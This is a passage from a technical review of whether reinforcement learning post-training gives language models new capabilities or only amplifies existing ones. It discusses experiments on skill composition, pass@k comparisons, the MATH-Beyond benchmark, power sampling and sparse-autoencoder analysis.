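The threshold may also be less sharp than it looks. About 100,000 of the GRPO problems were school problems. With six answers to each, as in the compute comparison, the model would write about 600,000 answers in one pass. Suppose its chance of a correct answer were 1 in 500,000 after 0.1% exposure and 1 in 1,000 after 1% exposure. It would then find about one correct answer at 0.1% and 600 at 1%. A gradual rise in the success rate could therefore look like a sudden change from complete failure to rapid learning. A longer run or easier GRPO problems might lower the exposure needed.

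Larger models would probably need less exposure, since Han and colleagues found that they learn new material from less text. Subjects are also less isolated from one another in natural text. A toy model trained without school problems may never encounter the words for different kinds of school, while a model trained on web-scale text without such problems would still learn what a school is from other passages.

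Other subjects could need much more pretraining exposure. The toy models had already learned calculations of up to 20 steps, and the school setting added only vocabulary and a few relations between quantities, nearly all of which two-operation examples could cover. Algebra requires new notation and new rules for rearranging equations, so examples as simple as x + 3 = 8 would leave out much of what a Grade 8 problem needs. If the skills in the simple examples can't be combined to solve the problem, a larger share of those examples won't help.

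Researchers could measure the threshold in a more natural setting by adding simple algebra to LittleLearner's corpus at several levels, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and repeating the GRPO training. To separate the effect of algebra's share of the corpus from the effect of its total quantity, they would also need to vary the size of the corpus. They would need a second series that included harder algebra too, because in the toy models a tenth of the exposure was enough when the examples covered the full range of difficulty.

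## Learning new combinations of known skills

The toy models learned to solve long school problems by combining calculations they already knew. Yuan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) designed an experiment to isolate this kind of learning. Their model first learns single operations through supervised fine-tuning, and combined problems appear only in the next stage.

### Nested string functions

The operations are 25 functions that transform a string of characters, for example by reversing it, removing its vowels or doubling every character. Each has a meaningless name such as func_16, so the model can't guess from the name what the function does. In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of one function and a short string, asked for the output, and kept the correct worked answers. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000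 of these examples. To reproduce the answers, the model had to learn what each name stood for. Training a model to imitate its own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning.

In the second stage, the model saw only function names. A Level 2 problem nests two functions, a Level 3 problem nests three, and so on. The team trained the model with a variant of GRPO on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of the others, so the model could not succeed by memorising pairs.

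One of the Level 3 problems asks for func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function comes first:

1. func_2 removes the vowels, which leaves htk.
2. func_14 doubles every character, which gives hhttkk.
3. func_10 alternates between lower and upper case, which gives hHtTkK.

The order matters, because swapping the last two steps would give hhTTkk. After the first stage alone, the model only changed the case of the original string and answered hToEk. After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model left out the doubling and answered hTk. After reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems, it answered correctly, although it first doubled the wrong string and repeated several steps.

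### Deeper nesting and a different task

Practice on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. Reinforcement learning on Level 1 problems raised accuracy at that level to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% at Level 2 and near zero from Level 3 up. Reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems raised accuracy to 64% at Level 2. It also raised accuracy on deeper nesting that the model had never practised, from about 5% to almost 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4.

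These scores are still well below what the model's skill with single functions would allow. If it applied each function correctly 90% of the time and always followed the nesting, it would solve 73% of Level 3 problems and 66% of Level 4 problems. Part of the shortfall may come from functions that lengthen the string and make later steps harder.

At Levels 1 and 2, the starting model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew, as the amplification view predicts. At Level 5, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Reinforcement learning had therefore brought new solutions into the model's effective support. The starting model could already solve many Level 2 problems given enough attempts, so training began by rewarding and amplifying those solutions.

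Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the trained model's mistakes on Level 3 problems. Before the second stage, the trained model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers and misread it in more than 35%. After reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems, it never ignored the nesting, and 55% of its answers failed because it applied a single function incorrectly.

Another possible explanation for this change is that the first stage, which consisted entirely of problems with one function, taught the model to stop after one. Llama had surely seen a lot of code with nested functions in pretraining, so reinforcement learning may have partly undone a habit that fine-tuning created. The team could check this by giving the original Llama model nested problems with the code in the prompt. If it followed the nesting well, the later training would have restored an ability more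 than created one.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 95, 14 and 18, for example, the player can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on single string functions and basic Countdown skills, then trained it with reinforcement learning on string problems only.

| Reinforcement learning on strings | Accuracy on three-number Countdown |
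|---|---|
| None | about 17% |
| Single functions | about 20% |
| Single functions and pairs | 35% |

A model with the same string training but no Countdown fine-tuning failed completely at Countdown. Learning to combine string functions therefore helped with a different task, but only when the model already had that task's basic skills. What carried over is less clear. Countdown requires searching for a sequence of operations, whereas a string problem specifies the sequence, so the shared skill may be as general as keeping track of intermediate results.

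A model might also solve longer problems by repeating a familiar step more often. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) distinguishes this from combining steps in new ways by representing each Countdown solution as a tree. In (a + b) × (c − d), two separate calculations are combined at the end, whereas in a − (b × (c + d)), each calculation is nested inside the next. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers and also produced tree shapes that were absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with trees nested to the right, like the second example, so the difficulty depends on the structure of a combination as well as its length.

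### Practising the parts and practising the whole

Other tasks show the same gap between practising single operations and combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses lists, trees and other programming data structures. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined problem, it might then have to delete the item at position 0, leaving [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3].

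GRPO training on single steps improved performance on those steps but helped little with combined problems, while training on combined problems improved both. The difference was largest on a task that required splitting a calculation into branches and merging the results later. All models did the single steps of this task almost perfectly, but as the problems grew, the whole-task score of the model given GRPO training only on single steps quickly fell to near zero.

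*Composition-RL* (2026) tests larger models on less artificial problems, made by joining existing problems with checkable answers into longer ones. After reinforcement learning on two-part problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. The models trained on the original problems already solved many of the three-part problems, so the gains may largely reflect greater reliability rather than new ability.

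### Supervised training on the same problems

Yuan and colleagues also applied repeated rejection fine-tuning to the Level 2 problems to test whether combined problems are enough without reinforcement learning. In each round, the model answered the problems and was then trained on its correct answers. With this method, the model reached only 15% at Level 2 and at most 2.6% at Level 3, compared with 64% and 27% with reinforcement learning.

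Reinforcement learning and rejection fine-tuning both learn from the model's own answers, so the source of the training answers can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less probable, including the many that ignore the nesting. Another possible reason is that it samples new answers after every update, whereas rejection fine-tuning uses one large batch per round. The learning rates also differed by a factor of 20. Yuan and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

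This comparison provides little evidence about demonstrations from another source. He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct solutions written by a program. The model did well on problems of the size it was trained on but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. Supervised training can therefore teach a combination of skills, at least for problems of a familiar size.

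Fine-tuning on short combinations of skills may even be necessary before reinforcement learning can teach longer ones, according to an experiment that seems to contradict the string results. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used arithmetic on eleven symbols that stand for the numbers 0 to 10. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on single problems, then used GRPO on chains of three to five problems, where each problem after the first needed the previous answer. The model did not improve, even though it had the separate skills. When the fine-tuning data also included chains of two, GRPO produced large gains on the longer chains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't teach composition from scratch.

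The two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with two-part problems, some of which their model could already solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with problems that had three or more parts. Their model had never chained problems in this format, so it may have produced no correct answers to reward. They could test this by starting GRPO on two-part problems. If the model then learned, the choice of starting problems would explain the different results. To predict the outcome, researchers have to measure how often the model already produces complete solutions.

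### Two operations on digit strings

Qu measured this for three small models. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applying F and then G to 52814 gives 28145 and then 58145, whereas applying G first gives 82814 and then 28148. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G.

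Qu trained six versions of each model, each with a different history of supervised training, and then gave each version 150 GRPO updates. A solution earned a reward only if every intermediate string was correct. The table gives pass@1 before and after GRPO, averaged over three runs.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
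| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Both Qwen models still solved none after GRPO. After training on only 100 examples of combinations, the Qwen models solved about 5% of problems per attempt, and GRPO raised this to between 31% and 45%.

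Gemma improved without any such examples because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before GRPO. With 64 attempts at each problem, that could be as few as 6 correct answers in 128,000 attempts, or about one in 21,000. The test had only 9,600 attempts, so at the same success rate there was roughly a 64% chance of seeing no correct answer. Gemma therefore looked identical to the Qwen models in the test, even though it had a few successes to learn from.

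Several of the trained models had a pass@64 barely above their pass@1. Gemma, for instance, reached 50.0% with 64 attempts and 47.6% with one. If this pattern held within each run, Gemma solved about half of the problems almost every time and never solved the rest, perhaps because it had learned only certain sequences of operations. But the table gives only averages across runs, so some runs may instead have succeeded and others failed.

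### An operation learned only in combinations

The results are harder to explain for the models that learned F and then 300 combinations. Their training included G only inside longer problems, and when Qu tested them on G alone, they were right at most 1% of the time. Yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and GRPO raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%.

A likely explanation is that the test of G did not measure whether the models could perform G. These models had practised many prompts with a single operation, which was always F, so they may have learned to rotate the string whenever a prompt contained only one operation, whatever its name. Their ability to perform G could then appear only in longer prompts.

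Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that reinforcement learning can separate skills a model has learned together. They used string functions modelled on those of Yuan and colleagues. After reinforcement learning on combined problems, a model performed single functions as accurately as one trained directly on them and also solved new combinations. Qu tested G in isolation only before GRPO, so Qu's models may have been able to perform it separately afterwards.

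Kong and colleagues also treat the handling of intermediate results as a separate skill, which they call routing. A problem might require the model to use the latest result or an earlier one. When they left a function or a type of routing out of reinforcement learning, practising it in isolation did not repair the loss, and the model needed combined problems that used it. If routing is a separate skill, the Qwen models that had mastered F and G had still not learned to pass the result of one to the other.

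### What the three regimes predict

Qu uses the two measurements, of complete solutions and of single operations, to predict what post-training will do.

| Regime | Complete solutions | Single operations | Expected effect of GRPO | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Found by sampling | Reliable | Pass@1 rises much more than pass@k at large k | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
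| Composition-limited | Very rare | Reliable | Both rise if some answers earn a reward; otherwise no change | Examples of combinations, easier problems or rewards for steps |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare | At least one unreliable | Little or no change | Demonstrations or mid-training on the missing operation |

The boundaries are gradual, and Qu has no general rule for where to draw them. They also depend on the training budget, since a solution that appears once in 20,000 attempts is useful only if the model makes enough attempts to find it.

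In the experiment, how often a model produced complete solutions predicted the results better than its accuracy on single operations. The models that learned F and 300 combinations failed the test of G and rarely produced complete solutions. They would therefore count as acquisition-limited, but GRPO improved them substantially. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't establish that testing single operations improves the predictions.

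Qu also proposes a test to find where a solution fails. The experimenter gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures H(t), the rate at which it completes the rest correctly. The composition gap is H(t) − H(0). In the string problem above, one could supply the intermediate result hhttkk and ask only for the last step. If the model then usually succeeded but rarely solved the whole problem, it could apply the final function but had trouble getting to that step. The same test could separate Grade 8 problems that need a plan unfamiliar to LittleLearner from those that need an operation it can't perform.

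### Remembered facts and facts in the prompt

A model can answer many questions correctly before reinforcement learning and still gain little from it. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) showed this with questions about invented people. A combined question requires two skills, recalling facts learned in training and using facts given in the prompt. For example, the prompt might state who edits a magazine, and the model might have to name the occupation of the editor's business partner, which it can only know from training.

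The questions follow chains of two to five relations, such as "business partner" and then "occupation". Cheng and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on chains from the combined training questions, new chains of familiar relations, and chains with a relation that appeared in no training question.

| Training | Familiar chains | New chains | Chains with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
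| SFT on the two separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| The same, then GRPO on 12,800 combined questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| SFT on combined questions only | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| SFT on separate skills and combined questions | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning on about 181,000 combined questions gave the best results on familiar chains but the worst on chains with a new relation. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to memorised patterns. Applying GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, after separate training doubled the score on the hardest questions.

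Cheng and colleagues then applied the same reinforcement learning to a model that had learned the separate skills and to one that had learned combined questions. The first model kept a clear lead over its version from before reinforcement learning even with 512 attempts per question, while the second model's lead had disappeared by 32 attempts. They conclude that reinforcement learning created a new skill in the first model and only amplified existing ones in the second.

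Lower initial accuracy does not explain the larger gain. Models trained on just 10% or 20% of the combined questions started at about the same accuracy as the model with separate skills, but GRPO hardly improved them. The difference may lie in how each model reached its correct answers. If a model looks up one fact at a time, rewarding a correct answer strengthens a procedure it can use on many other chains, whereas rewarding an answer from a memorised chain teaches it little that helps with others.

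The mistakes that remained after GRPO fit this account. Before GRPO, 86% of errors in the model with separate skills involved a fact given in the prompt, usually near the start of the chain. After GRPO, 70% involved a remembered fact, usually much later in the chain. The model had become better at connecting the two kinds of knowledge and now failed mainly at recalling facts, much as the string model came to fail mainly on single functions.

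Still, Cheng and colleagues go too far in calling the new mechanism "functionally absent" before GRPO. The model with separate skills already answered between a quarter and a third of the combined questions correctly, so it must sometimes have connected remembered facts with facts in the prompt. After GRPO, it did so on many more questions, including some it had not solved in 512 attempts.

The last row of the table also weakens the claim that only reinforcement learning can produce this kind of generalisation. SFT on a mixture of separate skills and combined questions came within 8 points of GRPO on chains with a new relation and did better on the other two kinds, so much of the benefit came from keeping the separate skills in the training data. In a repeat with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, starting from separate skills again worked better for new relations (37% against 17%), but starting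 from combined questions worked better on everything else.

### When rewards favour the wrong combination

Even a model with all the necessary skills and frequent rewards can learn the wrong combination. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a simplified model that only has to choose which known skill to use at each step. For each choice, they define the task-advantage ratio

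ρ = P(correct final answer | the model makes this choice) / P(correct final answer | it makes another choice).

Training on successful answers makes a choice more probable if ρ is above 1 and less probable if ρ is below 1.

In their example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model has to write two more digits, each 1 or 2. The checker always accepts 1, 1, but it also accepts 2, 2 if the prompt was 1. The best policy is therefore to write 1 twice. Suppose the base model writes 1 with probability p at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Hence

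ρ = 2p / (1 − p),

which is above 1 only when p is above 1/3. A base model with p = 0.5 learns to write 1 every time. One with p = 0.2 learns to write 2 every time and is right only half the time, although it could perform the correct solution from the start.

Barzilai and colleagues prove that if the correct choice at every step raises the chance of success by at least a fixed proportion, the number of training updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Learning takes exponentially longer when a correct choice helps only if all the others are correct too. One such task is to multiply the numbers in a hidden subset of a list of 20, each either 1 or −1. A single mistake about which numbers belong makes the result no better than a coin toss. For a base model that chooses at random, the correct choice at any one step raises the chance of success by only about one part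 in 524,000.

However, the favourable result counts updates and leaves out much of the sampling needed to find correct answers. The analysis assumes that the model keeps sampling until it has a correct answer to learn from. For the Qwen models that knew F and G but never combined them, finding a correct answer was the whole difficulty.

### Does a new combination count as a new capability?

Yuan and colleagues define new skills as reasoning strategies that let a model solve "previously unsolvable problems" by systematically combining existing capabilities. Their Level 5 results come close to meeting this definition, since the trained model solved many problems that the starting model had failed in all 1,024 attempts. The trained model also handled functions absent from its reinforcement learning, so it had not merely memorized answers.

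A sceptic can reply that Llama already had what it needed. Before reinforcement learning, it knew the functions, had seen nested code in pretraining, and could solve some Level 2 problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) similarly describes gains on several compositional benchmarks as a better ranking of candidate answers and a weaker bias towards combinations common in training.

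Both descriptions can be true of the same training run. Suppose a model carries out each step of a five-step problem correctly 10% of the time, and training raises this to 60%. Each step was already in the model's effective support, so every change is amplification. But the chance of a complete solution rises from 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, to 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model would have about a 1% chance of solving the problem, and the trained model would be almost certain to solve it. Amplifying each step can therefore enable a model to solve problems it almost never solved before.

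Pass@k can still miss some new learning. In one experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught a model two ways to solve each arithmetic problem, forwards from the start or backwards from the result. The demonstrations used one or the other at random, so they didn't show which method suited which problem. The model learned this through GRPO, and its accuracy on longer problems rose from 47% to 96%. With enough attempts, the starting model would often have picked the better method by chance, so pass@k at large k would show a much smaller gain.

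It is therefore reasonable to call a combination of skills a new capability if the model had almost no practical chance of producing complete solutions before training and can now apply what it learned to new cases. By this standard, Yuan and colleagues' model gained a new capability at the deeper levels, and Gemma probably did with the digit strings. At Level 2, where the starting model caught up when given more attempts, most of the gain was amplification.

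None of these experiments shows that a model can acquire a missing operation from rewards. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning could also teach the single functions. In the closest test, Qu's models that had learned only F stayed at zero. G is very simple, and a model that replaced the first digit at random would perform it correctly one time in ten. But nothing led the models to try this in the right place, and because they never produced a complete solution, GRPO could not teach them.

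## Repeated sampling: does reinforcement learning find answers the starting model cannot?

Researchers know exactly which skills a model has practised in experiments with digit strings or nested functions. They rarely know this about models trained on web-scale data, so they usually compare pass@k before and after reinforcement learning, with hundreds of attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues published the best-known comparison in April 2025, using models trained with then-current methods.

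### Crossing curves

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They compared each with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, without supervised fine-tuning first. They drew 128 or 1,024 answers to each problem in six test sets. For programming and for questions about images, they started from models that had already been fine-tuned, because reinforcement learning on base models was unstable for those tasks.

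The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics tests with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The results for programming and images followed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection.

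| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the narrowing on new problems came late in training. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on new ones, and pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points. By then the model was overfitting to its 2,000 training problems, so a larger training set might have delayed the drop in pass@256.

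The narrowing is also less general than the headline result suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same problems, and the 150-step run was the one for GRPO. At pass@256, three of the six scored slightly higher than the base model on new problems, by at most 0.6 points. All six scored higher on MATH500, though the base model already solved 96% of it. The stronger finding is that no algorithm produced a large gain at 256 attempts, though all six more than doubled pass@1.

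According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), reinforcement learning helps when a model's most common answer to a problem is correct, and does harm when the correct answer is present but less common than a wrong one. Sampling could partly explain why a model stops solving such problems. Yue and colleagues drew eight answers per question in training, and a correct solution that the model produces 2% of the time is missing from about 85% of such groups. Meanwhile, updates from other problems may strengthen the approach that leads to the wrong answer. Consistent with this, drawing 32 answers per question instead of eight raised pass@128, although the base model still scored higher.

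### Were the solutions already there?

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. AIME24 consists of the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of them at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a list of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of the same 20.

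They then asked whether the base model would have written the trained model's answers. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a question x and an answer with T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …] / T),

which equals 1 if the model was certain of every token. For two randomly chosen AIME24 problems, both models wrote 16 answers each. Under the base model, the perplexity of the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model was very likely to produce such answers itself.

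A sample of two problems is small, and perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide the few that matter. If a model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If five of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 1.15, yet the model would produce all five about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. So an answer can look typical of the base model but contain a sequence of tokens that the model would almost never produce. The overlap in solved problems is better evidence for the amplification view.

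Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen math model fine-tuned on long solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, had a pass@k well above the base model's at every k. Yue and colleagues attribute this to reasoning patterns learned from the teacher. However, the distilled model and the one trained with reinforcement learning also differed in their training problems and amount of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher.

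### Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer within 1,024 attempts. A high pass@1024 on such a test may therefore be weak evidence of reasoning.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They had the base model answer the AIME24 problems without reasoning, and removed 12 that it occasionally got right this way. On the remaining 18, the curves looked much the same. They also read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out an ambiguous case, and four of six for the trained model. Guessing also can't explain the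 programming results, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-32B with a variant of GRPO. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both the final answer and the written reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times.

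The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The lead was largest on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to be in the base model's training data. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and another competition test, because the base model soon found sound solutions itself, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

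Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability β. If a share c of the sampled solutions is sound, the average GRPO advantage of a sound solution in a large group is

(1 − c)(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With c = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, this is about +1.0, while faulty solutions average about −0.4. Training therefore favours sound reasoning without ever inspecting it. But the formula applies only to groups that already contain some sound solutions, so it describes amplification and leaves open how a model would find its first one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption α > β can fail, in which case training would reinforce faulty reasoning.

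Wen and colleagues' AIME results are the most direct challenge to the claim that the base model can do everything the trained one can. Their main weakness is the judge, which had to assess whether reasoning was complete as well as accurate. It may therefore have rejected short but valid solutions from the base model more often than the trained model's fuller ones. Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand and obtained similar results when they required all of its verdicts to agree, but neither rules out a consistent bias toward one style. A panel of mathematicians could settle this by grading both models' solutions without knowing which model wrote them.

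*Beyond Pass@k* accounts for guessing by requiring a model to solve a problem reliably. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the model's answers are correct. A problem that a model solves in 2 of 1,000 attempts counts towards pass@1000 but not towards Cover@0.1. The new measure changes the ranking of several training methods. However, it can't separate amplification from new capability, because raising a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 50% also raises its score.

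### Benchmarks with no room for improvement

A test can't reveal new capabilities if the starting model already solves nearly everything on it. Du, Tang and colleagues ran into this limit in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which used GSM8K, a set of elementary word problems. They picked out 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it, then sampled the original model 64 times on each.

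| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The original model could already solve all 29 problems, so reinforcement learning had only made success more frequent. The selection made this likely, because Du and colleagues counted a problem as initially unsolved if the model failed it in a single attempt, always choosing the most probable token. The model solved these problems fairly often, with an average success rate of 23.5%. The result is clear evidence of amplification on easy problems, but it does not show what happens on hard ones.

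In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from problems that models had failed. They started with 53,682 competition-style problems, removed those that an automatic grader might misjudge, and kept some that a 7-billion-parameter model could not solve in 16 attempts. They also required a stronger model to reproduce each official answer, to guard against errors in the answer key. They then sampled 1,024 answers per problem from each of many open models. At least one model failed on each of the 181 problems in the final set, and all the base models failed on 41 of them. The problems cover ordinary secondary-school topics, and their median difficulty for people is 4 out of 10.

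For each starting model, the team took the problems it had never solved and counted how many its trained version solved in 1,024 attempts.

| Trained model | Later training | Problems the starting model never solved | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (10%) |
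| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues count every newly solved problem as an expansion of the model's abilities, which is too generous. A model with a one-in-2,000 chance of solving a problem fails all 1,024 attempts about 60% of the time, and would have about a 40% chance of solving it in another 1,024. Some of the smaller models' six to eleven successes could therefore have appeared without any training. A second batch of answers from the starting model would give the right baseline. Chance is a less likely explanation for Skywork's 21%, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that its training encouraged more varied answers.

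DeepScaleR scored low even though it had probably trained on some of these problems, since the benchmark draws partly on the DeepScaleR problem collection. If its starting model never solved them, GRPO would have had no correct answers to reinforce. The distilled models did far better, but they started from different base models and learned from a stronger teacher, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of training.

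Failed attempts can't prove that a trained model has lost a solution either. A model that fails 256 times may still produce the solution rarely, so whether it appears to solve a narrower range of problems after training also depends on how many times it is sampled.

### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning only redistributes probability, a different way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. With the paper's setting of α = 4, an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

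Lowering the temperature does something similar to each token separately, which can give different results. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 40% of the time, and after A it always continues the same way. The other 60% of the time it begins with B and splits evenly between three continuations, so each complete B answer has a probability of 20%. Squaring the first-token probabilities gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.36, so the model chooses B 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives A 0.16 and the three B answers a total of 0.12, so the model chooses A 57% of the time. Power sampling thus favours an opening that leads to one likely answer over one that leads to many unlikely ones.

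Nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their algorithm picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and usually keeps the new version if the model gives it a higher probability. It uses no checker, answer key or training.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
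| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO on MATH problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain, and lowering the temperature achieved 67%. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning here is therefore available from the base model without further training. Power sampling also kept the base model's variety, with a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k greater than 1. Its largest lead over GRPO was on programming with a small Phi model, but that result is less impressive because GRPO had lowered the model's score from 21% to 13%.

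Power sampling generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later versions are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports speed-ups of 7 to 40 times with similar accuracy, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups of up to 12.6 times by rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain.

Du and colleagues reproduced the gains from a short run of reinforcement learning even more directly, by changing the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into features people can interpret, and found that the run had substantially changed only about ten features, strengthening some and weakening others. Most of the strengthened ones concerned layout, such as line breaks and the marks around formulas. Adding the strengthened features to the original model's activity raised its score under strict grading from 5.0%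 to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored formatting and checked only the answer, so the short run had mostly taught the model to present answers so that the grader could find them. Longer training improved the mathematics as well, with accuracy regardless of format rising from 30% to 41% after 2,000 more steps.

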